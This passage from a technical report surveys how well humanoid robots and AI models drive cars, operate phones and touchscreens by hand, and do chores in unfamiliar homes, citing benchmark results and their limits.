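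In the pedal run, Musashi accelerated, braked when it recognised a person ahead, accelerated again and braked when it recognised a car horn. It stopped the car both times but held its target speed badly. For the first minute the car slowed because the road offered more resistance than the rollers had, and later it sped up on a downhill stretch. The network had never encountered a slope and had no input that could detect one. PID controllers accumulate past error, which is a standard way to correct steady disturbances like these, so the learned controller might not outperform one on a hill as it did on the rollers. The published comparison doesn't test this.

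In the steering run, Musashi held the brake at a red light, released it when the light changed and turned right at a crossing. The car crept forward without the accelerator, as many automatic cars do when the driver releases the brake. Musashi pushed the wheel round with both hands, moved them back one at a time and pushed again. It took 70 seconds to turn the wheel by 180 degrees and about two minutes to complete the corner. During the turn, a person also told the robot to turn the wheel first right and then left.

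These tests showed controlled acceleration and steering only in separate runs. TechRadar wrote that the robot drove around the campus "without incident", which is true but suggests a longer and more complete drive than the paper describes. The body of heise online's *Humanoid robot drives car autonomously* is more careful, giving the speed as walking pace and noting that the results didn't justify sending the robot into traffic.

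Musashi used a standard object-recognition program to look for cars, people and traffic lights, but it didn't look for lane markings and couldn't judge distance. Measuring distance by comparing images from two cameras requires their exact placement, which keeps changing because Musashi's eyes swivel. Instead, the robot braked when the outline box around a person was large enough and near the centre of the picture. A one-metre-tall child 5 metres away looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult 8.5 metres away, so the car would get closer to the child before braking.

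Kawaharazuka and colleagues are frank about what remains:

- The robot can't get into the car, work out where it is or plan a route.
- It presses the brake but can't yet vary the pressure to slow down smoothly.
- It pushes the wheel with open hands, because its fingers sometimes catch on the wheel and it can't free them.
- It recognises pedestrians and traffic lights only by day. At night a person can still make them out in the camera images, but the software cannot.
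- It gets the car's speed from the car's own software. The team tried to estimate speed from camera images, but the estimates were too noisy, especially when the car was moving slowly.

The electronic speed reading would break the rule against data links in the test described in the previous section. This may be fairly easy to fix, for instance by pointing a camera at the speedometer. The lack of distance estimation is more serious, since nearly every decision in traffic depends on how far away something is.

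The researchers describe Musashi as the first robot to sit in a car and drive it with both arms without a jig. The paper gives no success rate for either outdoor run, and the experiments don't show whether Musashi could drive reliably even on the same short course. The researchers write that the field needs a standard measure of performance, such as the time to complete a fixed course, and that a measure of safety would be harder to define.

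### Robots in go-karts

More recent demonstrations use commercially available humanoids, but in simpler vehicles. TNG Technology Consulting, a software company in Munich, owns G1PO, a G1 humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. The company's *Unitree G1 Roboter "G1PO"* (2025) lists 43 joint motors, lidar and hands that control their grip force. Its *Humanoid robot takes the wheel* (2025) describes a show race in which G1PO, in a go-kart, competed against a GT3 racing car, with people helping the robot steer.

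A few weeks later, two of the company's engineers presented the project in *Selbstfahrende humanoide Roboter fährt Go-Kart* (Klingmann and Weyer, 2025). Their slides cover keeping the robot firmly seated, turning the wheel, driving with an Xbox game controller, and adding a depth camera and lidar. They end with people "in the loop" and describe the robot as a platform for learning. These items suggest a mixture of remote control and partial automation, although the title describes a self-driving humanoid. TNG Technology Consulting's *Talk at the Deutsches Museum* (2026) announced that a lecture there in May would end with a go-kart ride with G1PO at the wheel.

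A kart is much easier for a robot to use than a car, because it has no door, roof or mirrors and normally runs on a closed track with no pedestrians or signs. These demonstrations show that a small company can now put an off-the-shelf humanoid behind a steering wheel, which in 2015 took specialist teams with robots prepared for the purpose. They don't show that robots have become much better at driving.

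### Which parts robots have shown

| Part of the task | Best evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | No clear public demonstration | DARPA did not set this task, and Musashi could not do it |
| Sitting | Musashi, without a jig | One microcar |
| Starting the car | Musashi turned a key and pulled a handbrake | Separate tests, outside any drive |
| Steering | Musashi turned a right-angled corner with both arms | About two minutes, with a person's command |
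| Using the pedals | Musashi reached a set speed quickly and braked for a person | Good speed control only on rollers |
| Watching road and mirrors | Musashi recognised people, cars and traffic lights, and a person in a mirror | Daylight, with no distances or lane markings |
| Getting out | Robots at the 2015 DARPA contest | Operators in control at a distance |

Better software could help with some parts of the task more than others. Recognition is the most likely to have improved already, because Musashi used a general-purpose detector that is now several generations old, and newer models can both spot people and read signs. Getting into the car depends much more on the robot's body, and the interior has many edges that could snag a finger.

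Combining steering and braking is a separate difficulty because a driver has to slow down before a corner and speed up again on the way out. Musashi's steering run avoided this by letting the car creep. For another vehicle, Kawaharazuka and colleagues expect to have to retrain both the muscle map and the pedal model and to teach the robot where the key and handbrake are. The pedal model needs only a minute of data, but the robot collects it by pressing the accelerator at random, which is acceptable on rollers but dangerous on a street. A robot in a rented car would therefore have to learn more cautiously or start with a model that already covers many cars.

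### Robot drivers and built-in automation

Car engineers have begun to discuss whether robots should drive cars at all. ika's *Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2026), a press release from the automotive engineering institute at RWTH Aachen University, raises the question in its title of whether humanoid robots will take over driving. Automated driving systems built into the car are the alternative, and they already work. The Star's *AI helps pave the way for self-driving cars* (2026) cites Waymo's robotaxis in the United States and Apollo Go's in China as proof that cars can drive reliably with no person responsible.

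Koga and colleagues argue for a robot driver because it can use a car without any special modification and can also do other work, such as carrying things. Their colleagues also list helping old people, housework and disaster response. A self-driving system built into the car can't do this other work, such as carrying shopping into the house.

This versatility also affects the cost. The sensors and computers in a self-driving car go unused while it is parked. Suppose a small business uses each of its five vans for an hour a day, at different times. One robot could drive all five and spend the rest of the day loading them. With built-in systems, the business would need five, and would still need someone to do the loading. However, a robot takes up a seat and can drive only one van at a time, so one robot would not be enough if two vans had to leave at once.

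Built-in automation drives better than a robot in the driver's seat, largely because designers can position cameras, lidar and radar so that they leave no blind spots. A robot's sensors could be better than human eyes, but the car's pillars and headrests would still block part of their view.

An electronic command also reaches the brakes sooner than a foot can. Musashi's software chose a pedal command every fifth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, and the foot then still has to move. Limbs can fail in ways that a wired system can't, such as when a foot slips, a finger gets trapped or a cord breaks. The Tokyo researchers suggest that their robot could adapt to a ruptured muscle by continuing to learn, but they concede that driving requires a faster response.

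Early trials on public roads are also harder to run safely with a robot driver. When engineers test a self-driving car, a human safety driver can sit at the normal controls and take over. A robot driver occupies that seat, so the human has to sit elsewhere with a duplicate brake or a stop button. This arrangement also raises the question of who legally counts as the driver.

The strongest argument for the robot is the number of existing cars that can't drive themselves, but add-on electronics can automate some of these cars too. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place sans entraînement* describes the DrivingBench experiment, in which language models drove an ordinary Corolla through a kit made for cars without automation. Where a car accepts electronic commands for steering and braking, such a kit removes one of the robot's main advantages. The robot keeps that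 advantage with older and simpler vehicles, and with ones that their owners don't want to alter.

New cars may also stop providing the controls that a humanoid would need to drive them. The Star's *Some robotaxis in the US approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that American regulators are clearing the way for robotaxis with no steering wheel, and eventually perhaps no brake pedal. At a trade show in January 2026, one company displayed a dashboard for an autonomous car with a steering wheel that emerges when someone needs it.

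Built-in automation looks like the better choice for regular transport on public roads, and robot drivers are unlikely to displace it. They make more sense for occasional, slow driving by a robot that is there for another reason, such as moving a van across a depot after unloading it or fetching a utility vehicle at a damaged plant. This also makes driving a more useful test of generality, because few companies have a commercial reason to engineer a humanoid specifically to drive, so one that drove well would be more likely to have learned through broad training.

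## Operating phones and other touchscreens by hand

Using a phone should be easier for a robot than driving, because it takes almost no strength and a mistake rarely injures anyone. The robot has to understand the app well enough to know what to press, and then put a fingertip on the right few millimetres of glass. Software agents, which skip the second step, now complete most of the tasks in several standard tests. Robot arms can tap fairly accurately when somebody has fixed the phone in place. However, there appears to be no clear public demonstration of a robot picking up an ordinary phone, reading the screen with its own cameras and completing a task on it.

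### From a camera image to a tap

A robot that reads a phone by camera repeats the same cycle for every action:

1. A camera photographs the screen. Software corrects the perspective and brightness, finds the buttons and text fields, and reads the words.
2. A model chooses an action, such as tapping "Pay".
3. Software converts the button's position in the image into a position for the arm.
4. The arm touches the glass.
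5. The camera takes another picture, and the software checks whether the screen changed as expected.

The conversion in step 3 is simple because a phone screen is flat. A single 3 × 3 matrix H, called a homography, relates every point in the image to a point on the screen. For a button at pixel (u, v):

(a, b, c) = H × (u, v, 1)

X = a / c and Y = b / c

X and Y are the button's position on the glass in millimetres. Dividing by c corrects for perspective, which makes the far edge of the screen look smaller. Four points with known positions, such as the corners of the screen, are enough to calculate H. The software must also measure where the phone lies relative to the arm, and do so again whenever the phone moves.

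A touchscreen can help with this measurement because it registers where a finger landed. *Robotic Calibration Based on Haptic Feedback Improves Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) describes calibrating the arm of NICO, a humanoid with child-sized hands, by having it touch a 54 × 33 cm screen fixed in front of it. A robot could do something similar on a borrowed phone by drawing dots in a notes app and looking at where they appear.

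Most phone screens detect how a finger disturbs an electric field at the glass, so a plain plastic fingertip has no effect. NICO's researchers wrapped the robot's index finger in conductive material. A tap needs only brief contact, but to swipe, the arm must keep the finger on the glass while moving. If the finger lifts slightly, the phone may register a tap instead. Swipes need less precise aim than taps, though. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) found that software agents scrolled more accurately than they clicked because scrolling tolerates imprecise coordinates.

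### How small errors add up

Suppose a phone's letter keys are 6 mm wide, so a tap aimed at the centre of a key can be off by 3 mm to either side. The camera's estimate of the key's position has a standard error of 1 mm, and the arm's movement has one of 1.5 mm. Independent random errors combine as follows:

√(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 mm

If the errors follow a normal distribution and only sideways errors are counted, about 90% of taps will land on the right key. The robot would then type a seven-character car registration number correctly about 49% of the time. Halving both errors raises that rate to more than 99%, so a modest gain in accuracy can make the robot's typing reliable enough to use.

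Unlike random errors, a steady offset shifts every tap in the same direction. If somebody nudges the phone 1.5 mm sideways after calibration, only about 79% of taps will hit the right key, and the robot will type the full number correctly about 19% of the time. But the robot can correct the offset once it detects the shift.

Real systems are almost accurate enough to type on a phone. *A Multi-Modal Robotic Framework for Physical GUI Interaction Testing* (Freitas, 2026) describes a robot that tests phone apps by moving the phone against a fixed stylus, with a fixed camera pointed at the screen. Its taps had an average precision of 2.0 mm, which is good enough for most buttons but marginal for a keyboard. In trials with five Android apps in natural light, the software detected interface elements with 91% accuracy and read text with more than 95% accuracy.

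Freitas lists glare and changing light among the remaining problems. The software also uses Android's layout files, so these results don't show how well the system would work from camera images alone. For years, engineers have built robots to test apps, as *Robotic-supported Data Loss Detection in Android Applications* (2026) describes, but a tester can choose the phone, the lighting and the mount.

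### See-Control

In a project called See-Control, Zhao and colleagues built a robotic arm for household use. They argue that home robots will need to use phones because households already run much of their lives through them. People approve login prompts, scan QR codes, adjust appliances through the manufacturers' apps and arrange deliveries. A robot that couldn't do these things would often get stuck with a job almost finished.

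The researchers also surveyed 25 people, and 20 expected home robots to be able to operate a phone. The sample was small, and the respondents might have been just as happy with a robot that did the same things over the internet. Zhao and colleagues describe touch as a complement to software control.

The hardware is a computer, a phone and an arm that moves along three axes and touches the screen at one point. The agent can tap, swipe, type, go back or leave an app. The last three actions need workarounds, because the arm can't send them to the phone as commands. The agent goes back by swiping from left to right and leaves an app by swiping up from the bottom. To type, the software locates the first two keys in a row and uses the distance between them to calculate where the other keys are. This is quick, but errors grow along the row. If the measured distance is wrong by 0.2 mm, the calculated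 position of the tenth key is wrong by 1.8 mm.

The software finds words on the screen with a text-recognition program, and the arm taps the centre of the chosen word. To locate icons, an object detector draws a numbered box around each candidate, and a language model picks a number. This lets the model use its general knowledge without having to estimate coordinates.

The researchers tested the system on 155 tasks, 140 within one app and 15 across several. An easy task is calculating 1 + 1, which takes a person four steps. A hard one is putting fries from two different restaurants into a delivery basket, which takes twelve. They tested only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded at 63 of the 155 tasks, or 41%. The results for the single-app tasks were:

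| Type of task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and swipes only | 11 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 1 of 11 |
| Also typing, going back or leaving an app | 23 of 32 | 18 of 35 | 3 of 36 |

It also completed 2 of the 15 tasks that involved several apps.

Tasks that required workarounds succeeded about as often as the others, 43% against 46%. This suggests that the workarounds weren't the main problem, although the two groups contain different tasks. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the recorded attempts, attributing most failures to the software's recognition of the screen and the model's understanding of it. For example, the model often failed to work out, as a person easily would, that tapping the user's picture leads to the settings in some apps. The agent also often failed to recover from earlier mistakes. However, the researchers don't report how many taps missed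 their target, so the experiment doesn't fully separate errors in choosing what to press from errors in pressing it.

The arm can't pinch to zoom or make any other gesture that needs two fingers. The model also responds too slowly for games and other apps where the screen changes quickly.

### How well software agents know what to press

Software phone agents show the first problem more clearly because they send commands instead of touching the screen. Even with this advantage, GPT-4o scores only 31.2% in *PhoneCLI* (2026) on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in nine apps. A newer model would therefore probably have improved See-Control's results without any change to the arm.

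The most widely used test is AndroidWorld. It measures success by the state of the phone at the end of the task, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming to have finished (*OpenMobile-2*, 2026). The recent scores below come from *Coati* (2026), *Trace2World* (2026), *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *APPSim-Bench* (2026).

| Test | Tasks | Agent or model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
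| AndroidWorld | 116 tasks in 20 apps | Coati | 86.5% |
| MobileWorld, screen-only tasks | 117 tasks, many of them long | Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 82.1% |
| MobileWorld, screen-only tasks | The same 117 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% |
| PhoneHarness Bench | 124 tasks | PhoneHarness | 75.0% |
| APPSim-Bench, longest tasks | Tasks of 11 or more steps | Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% |

Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in length and difficulty and the agents act in different ways. PhoneHarness, for example, uses typed commands and other software tools when it can, and the screen only when it has to. A robot with only a finger would have to do everything through the screen.

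Even on the same test, the same agent can get very different scores. FinalRun's developer reported 97.4% on AndroidWorld, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured 71.6% and *Coati* measured 59.9%. Different models and settings may explain part of the gap, but a developer's own score is a poor guide to what others will get.

Success also depends heavily on the app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks in several apps that do the same job. For one group of tasks with contacts, the average success rate was 84.6% in one app and 9.0% in another. This matters for a test with a borrowed phone, where the robot can't choose a parking app it already knows.

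With a robot arm, the agent would also have to recover from mistakes more often. *AndroidFlux* compared agents that started tasks normally with agents that started just after a mistake. MobileRun, one of the better agents, succeeded in 79% of 80 tasks from a normal start and 68% after a mistake. A software agent makes such mistakes only when it chooses the wrong action, but a robot also makes them when its finger slips. If a task takes ten taps and each lands correctly 98% of the time, about 18% of attempts will include at least one bad tap.

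### From knowing to pressing

*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two problems directly, though with a simulated robot and a desktop computer instead of a phone. Five AI models attempted the same 40 tasks in three ways: through software, with one robot arm holding a rigid probe, and with two arms that had hands. When using the robot, the models saw the screen, keyboard and mouse only through cameras.

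Through software, the models completed between 31 and 39 of the 40 tasks. With the robot, GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 23 with the probe and 28 with the hands. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 15 and 16, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 and 3, and the other two models completed none. In 95 of the 96 successes with the robot, the same model had also completed the task through software. The models could therefore usually choose the right steps but often couldn't carry them out physically.

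The most common fault was a press that didn't register, which happened in 27% to 32% of attempts by the two GPT models and 40% to 70% of attempts by the others. When this happened with the probe, the tip was usually hovering above the keyboard. The two weakest models also pressed many keys by accident with the robot's forearm or the side of the probe.

When using the robot, the models avoided pointing where they could by switching to keyboard shortcuts. Mouse actions made up 43% of their commands through software, but only 5% to 6% of their inputs with the robot. A phone offers few such alternatives, since nearly every action involves touching a particular spot. However, a touchscreen is easier to press because it responds to light contact, while the simulated keys had to travel 2 mm. These differences make it hard to predict how the same models would do on a phone.

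The size of the gap also depends on the control interface. In See-Control, ordinary software converts a chosen point into an arm movement, so the model never has to estimate how far the finger is from the glass. In *ROSWORLD*, the models had to work out each small movement from camera images. See-Control's method is better for a phone fixed to a desk, but it is harder to use when the phone moves, because the software must keep updating the phone's position.

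Controlling the arm this closely is also slow. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts took a median of 33 decisions with the robot, compared with 8 through software. An attempt that used all 100 permitted decisions took two to five hours, mostly because the model was slow to respond, and a payment app might log the user out long before then.

### Picking up and holding the phone

A desk-mounted arm starts with an unlocked phone in a known position. It therefore leaves much of ordinary phone use untested:

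- picking the phone up and turning it the right way round
- unlocking it, which would also give the robot access to its owner's accounts
- holding it still in one hand while tapping with the other
- pressing the side buttons
- pointing its camera at a QR code or holding it against a payment terminal

The robot Freitas built can do a little of this. It can rotate the phone and press the volume and power buttons, but the phone sits in a rigid mount rather than a hand.

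In *Doing More with Less*, Shin and Jung (2026) built robot hands with one motor per finger and no sense of touch. An operator wearing motion-sensing gloves used a pair of them to pick up a smartphone and plug in a charging cable. The tasks the researchers highlight don't include using the screen. The demonstration suggests that fairly simple hands can pick up a phone, and that much of the remaining difficulty lies in perception and control.

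Holding the phone makes accurate tapping harder because both arms add error. In the earlier example, a second arm with the same 1.5 mm error would raise the combined error to about 2.3 mm. The share of taps that land on the right key would fall from 90% to 80%, and the chance of typing the registration number correctly from 49% to about 21%. The robot could avoid most of the added error by laying the phone on a flat surface. It could also watch its fingertip and the key in the same image and correct the movement just before contact, as people do.

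### Lift buttons, kiosks and control panels

Lift buttons are larger than phone keys and stay in one place, but the robot has to travel to them. He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, tested this in a real lift lobby with a two-armed wheeled robot. A person placed the robot in the lobby, and GPT-6 Astra wrote short programs to make it drive to the call button and reach out. The robot touched the correct button in all 12 trials, taking between 250 and 980 seconds each time.

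The researchers counted any contact between the gripper and the lift button as a success, even if it didn't call the lift, because the button was stiff and its light unreliable. A human operator told the robot when it had made contact, so the robot didn't have to check this itself. The experiment is good evidence that a general model can find and reach a button, but weaker evidence that it can press one.

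With only the basic controls, the robot took an average of 740 seconds from the standard starting point. When the model also had files describing the robot's dimensions, joints and cameras, the average fell to 348 seconds. The model used these files to calculate where the arm would reach, so it needed less trial and error.

Purpose-built systems can already use lifts as part of longer journeys. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Schulze and colleagues tested a one-armed wheeled robot in a care facility and a university building. The robot opened doors and rode lifts, completing 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. Riding a lift doesn't show that a robot pressed a button, because some buildings let robots call a lift over a network.

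Public touchscreens need less precision than phones. *Toucha11y* (2023), which describes a device that makes them accessible, takes 25 mm as a typical button width, about four times the width of the phone key in the example. The device works out its position from a photograph of the screen. This failed on a plain screen with too few recognisable features, so a simple design that is easy for people to read can be harder for a machine.

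*Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020) tested a robot that let a person operate a ventilator's touchscreen from a distance. A camera guided the final movement. The robot's taps were off by an average of about 3 mm both horizontally and vertically, with the largest errors near the edges and corners farthest from the camera. Some of the worst errors occurred when the software mistook another bright spot for the light it was tracking. A 3 mm error is minor on a 25 mm button, but it would put many taps on the wrong phone key.

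Some household appliances have flat buttons that need a firm press and respond only with a beep, so a robot may need to control its force and listen as well as look. A payment kiosk may require a card or phone held in the right place. Many recent cars put the heating and other controls on a central touchscreen, so the driving half of the test could also require touch input. The robot would have to reach sideways to the screen while the car's movement shook its arm, and keep watching the road.

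## Handling objects in unfamiliar homes

Robots can now fold laundry and make beds in homes they have never entered before. In most demonstrations, though, the developer had already trained the robot on the same chore elsewhere. Recent success rates for a complete chore range from 40% to 99%, as reported by the companies that built the robots.

How much such a result means depends on what was new to the robot. The home, the objects in it or the chore itself may be new, or nobody may have demonstrated the chore on that kind of robot. Developers call all of these cases "zero-shot", meaning without training examples, so a reader has to check which examples were missing.

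### From RT-2 to π0.7

Early VLAs such as RT-2 could often reach for an object that appeared in their training data only in web images, but they generally could not do a chore they had not been trained on.

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence used π0.5, a VLA, to control a robot in new homes. The company trained the model on data from several kinds of robot, web images and spoken instructions. The robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in this data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence released π*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to improve success rates and speed. In March 2026 it added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes.

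The company's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) builds on this earlier work. It describes a model with about 5 billion parameters. The model's unusually mixed training set includes demonstrations on many robots, video that people filmed from their own viewpoint, web data, and attempts by the company's earlier models, including failed ones.

Mixed data is risky because a network that learns from careful and clumsy attempts alike tends to produce something in between. Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling the data. Each episode has a speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and human annotators mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake. In the notation introduced earlier, the policy becomes

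π(Aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ)

where Aₜ is still the chunk of actions and oₜ the robot's observations. The context Cₜ contains the instruction, the current step ("open the fridge door") and the labels. When the robot is working, its software always requests quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The network has learned what poor attempts look like, and the labels steer it away from them.

The context can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates a new picture at least every four seconds. A picture can show details that are awkward to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold a handle.

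To test the labels, the researchers sorted their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the whole set. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while adding the weaker demonstrations without labels could make the robot worse.

The team tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, giving it 14 sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 scored much higher than π0.5 and π0.6. The score was the share of instructions the robot followed, so a robot that completed five steps out of six still got 83%. Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues reported success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

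One of those combinations was folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms in most of the training data. The company had no laundry data from these arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, and ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%. Demonstrators on the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms better.

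New chores are harder for robots than new homes. π0.7 could do some short new chores from an instruction alone, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker. But to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it first needed a person to coach it through each step in words. The team then trained a second policy on the coach's instructions, and this policy could replace the coach with about the same results. Adding a chore this way takes little work because nobody has to teleoperate the robot at any point.

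Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new, because a related skill may appear under another label. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills. Whether a task is new hardly matters to an owner who wants dinner cooked, but it matters more to anyone trying to predict where the robot will fail, because it may be completely unable to do a chore that needs a skill missing from the data.

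### Chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a new policy, Helix 2.5, on humanoids in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots' chores were making beds, folding towels and tidying toys. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring beforehand, gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person intervened for safety. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the data for these chores, and the company did not adjust the policy between homes.

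The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The rates for each chore come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |
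| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 40% |

If the trials were independent, the true overall success rate would probably lie between 52% and 61%. But trials in the same home had the same furniture and lighting, so the uncertainty is larger. The toy task may have the lowest success rate only because it involves 14 toys. A robot that puts away each toy 94% of the time would put away all 14 in about 42% of attempts.

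The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure had trained them on these chores elsewhere. The company also appears to have derived a separate version of the policy for each chore. If so, the three specialised versions would not meet the driving-and-phone test's requirement for a single policy.

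Before training Helix 2.5 on chores, Figure trained it on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. To measure what the videos contributed, the company trained a second policy on the same chores without them, and it completed about 9% of trials. Figure kept everything else the same and scored the trials blind, so the comparison is good evidence that training on videos of people helps a robot in new homes. However, the second policy started from random weights, so it was a weak baseline. Most developers start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for Helix 02.

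Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 worked in 30 unseen homes and matched the success rate Helix 02 had at a single site, with half as much data for the chores. Each of the three chores made up at most 1.9% of Index, which would be about 300,000 of its 16 million videos. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that all these numbers come from Figure and that no independent reviewer has checked them.

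Sunday Robotics, another Californian company, has focused on doing one chore reliably. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes it had never entered, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts, and Sunday had not specifically trained the robot on them. The policy learned first from examples by people wearing sensor gloves, then from practice on robots in the company's offices. Sunday measured the result itself, in employees' homes and short-term rentals.

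The gap between Sunday's 99.1% and Figure's 62% for towels doesn't establish that Sunday is far ahead, because the robots, homes, time limits and scoring rules all differ, and Memo doesn't have to keep its balance. The two results are compatible with the simple explanation that a developer can make a robot nearly perfect at one chore through heavy practice. Sunday says Memo is also learning to vacuum, tidy toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but that it can't yet do any of these reliably enough.

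Market Business News reports that a third company, 1X, is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will arrive with basic autonomy. The owner can book a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated chores.

### Tests that developers share

Results from a shared test are easier to compare than results from developers' own tests, because a developer can choose homes and chores that suit its robot. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a shared test with real robots. Evaluators at seven universities and institutes used the same type of robot but could use different tasks and surroundings. They compared seven policies in pairs, in more than 600 episodes. The researchers found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test at one site.

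RoboArena's varied tasks are hard to train for, but it compares policies in pairs, which produces only a ranking. The top policy may still fail most of the time if the others are worse, so RoboArena is better for choosing between policies than for deciding whether any of them is ready for a home.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge measures absolute performance, but in simulation. A simulated robot with wheels and two arms attempts household tasks such as making popcorn in a microwave or hanging pictures. In the first edition, which *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* describes, a task took 6.6 minutes on average. Each task has a list of goal conditions, and the score for an attempt is

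Q = conditions met / all conditions

Suppose the goal is to put three plates in a dishwasher and close its door. A robot that loads the plates but leaves the door open scores 0.75, and the attempt doesn't count as a full success.

In 2025 the winning entry scored 0.26 over 50 tasks. The runner-up, described in *Openpi Comet* (2025), scored 0.25 and completed 22 tasks. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks and a stricter time limit of one and a half times what a human teleoperator needed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new entry built from the 2025 winner. Its VLA scored 0.37 on the original 50 tasks and 0.39 on all 100. Performance was very uneven, with scores of at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on 8.

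The complete entry scored 0.446 and fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. It did better than the VLA alone because the team gave 14 difficult tasks to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 0.64 on them, compared with 0.11 for the VLA. The entry came ninth, so the best VLA of 2026 may be considerably better. Its score is the team's own measurement, because the organisers re-tested only the top-ranked entries.

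The long chores in BEHAVIOR are demanding, but they are a limited test of generalisation. Competitors received 200 demonstrations of every task, about 1,950 hours in all, and only the arrangement of the scene was new. The VLA that Larchenko and colleagues trained receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of reading instructions, so nobody could ask it to do a different task.

Larchenko and colleagues also report that many attempts failed after a single missed grasp, because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovering from a mistake.

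### Why hands are hard

To hold a drinking glass between two fingers, a robot has to press hard enough for friction to support the weight. If each finger presses with force N, the glass stays up when

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram glass and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger needs to press with about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each needs more than 7. Too little force drops the glass, and too much might break a thin one.

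Cameras are poorly suited to measuring grip force. If the fingertip and the glass together deform by 0.1 mm per newton, the difference between 3 and 7 newtons is 0.4 mm of movement. π0.7 uses images 448 pixels wide. If a wrist camera's image covers 20 cm, each pixel covers about 0.45 mm, so the difference is less than one pixel. The VLA for BEHAVIOR uses images half as wide.

A robot's fingers also block the view of the surfaces they touch. When the robot reaches into a bag or behind a cushion, its cameras may show nothing useful. To address this, Figure says it has added cameras to the palms and touch sensors to the fingertips of its newest humanoid. Helix 02 takes input from both.

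Soft objects pose a different difficulty because their shape can change. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a towel can bend anywhere, so a rough description might need the positions of 400 points on its surface, or 1,200 numbers, and folds hide many of those points. The robot can't calculate exactly how the towel will move when it pulls one corner, so it has to pull, check the result and adjust.

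A robot also has to react quickly when an object slips. π0.7 typically carries out 15 or 25 actions before it switches to a new chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 actions a second. A glass that slips free falls 44 cm in 0.3 seconds. People automatically tighten their grip at the first sign of slipping. To do the same, a robot would need a touch sensor connected to a fast control loop below the main policy.

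Yet most robot training data contains no touch. Videos of people show where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint readings, and BEHAVIOR's simulated robot has no touch sensors either. Sunday tries to fill this gap with gloves that cost about $200 each to make. The gloves have the same shape and sensor layout as Memo's hands, so a person doing chores in them produces the same kinds of readings that the robot will later have.

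Robots without touch sensors can still do more than one might expect. With simple two-jawed grippers, π0.7 peels vegetables, makes espresso and folds laundry. In Figure's tests, success rates were higher for the soft objects than for the toys, although the scoring rules differed. The teleoperator who plugged in a charging cable with Shin and Jung's robot hands, described earlier, also had to rely on sight.

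Joint readings explain part of this, because they contain some information about force. A simple controller pushes a gripper towards its commanded position roughly like a spring:

F = k × (commanded position − actual position)

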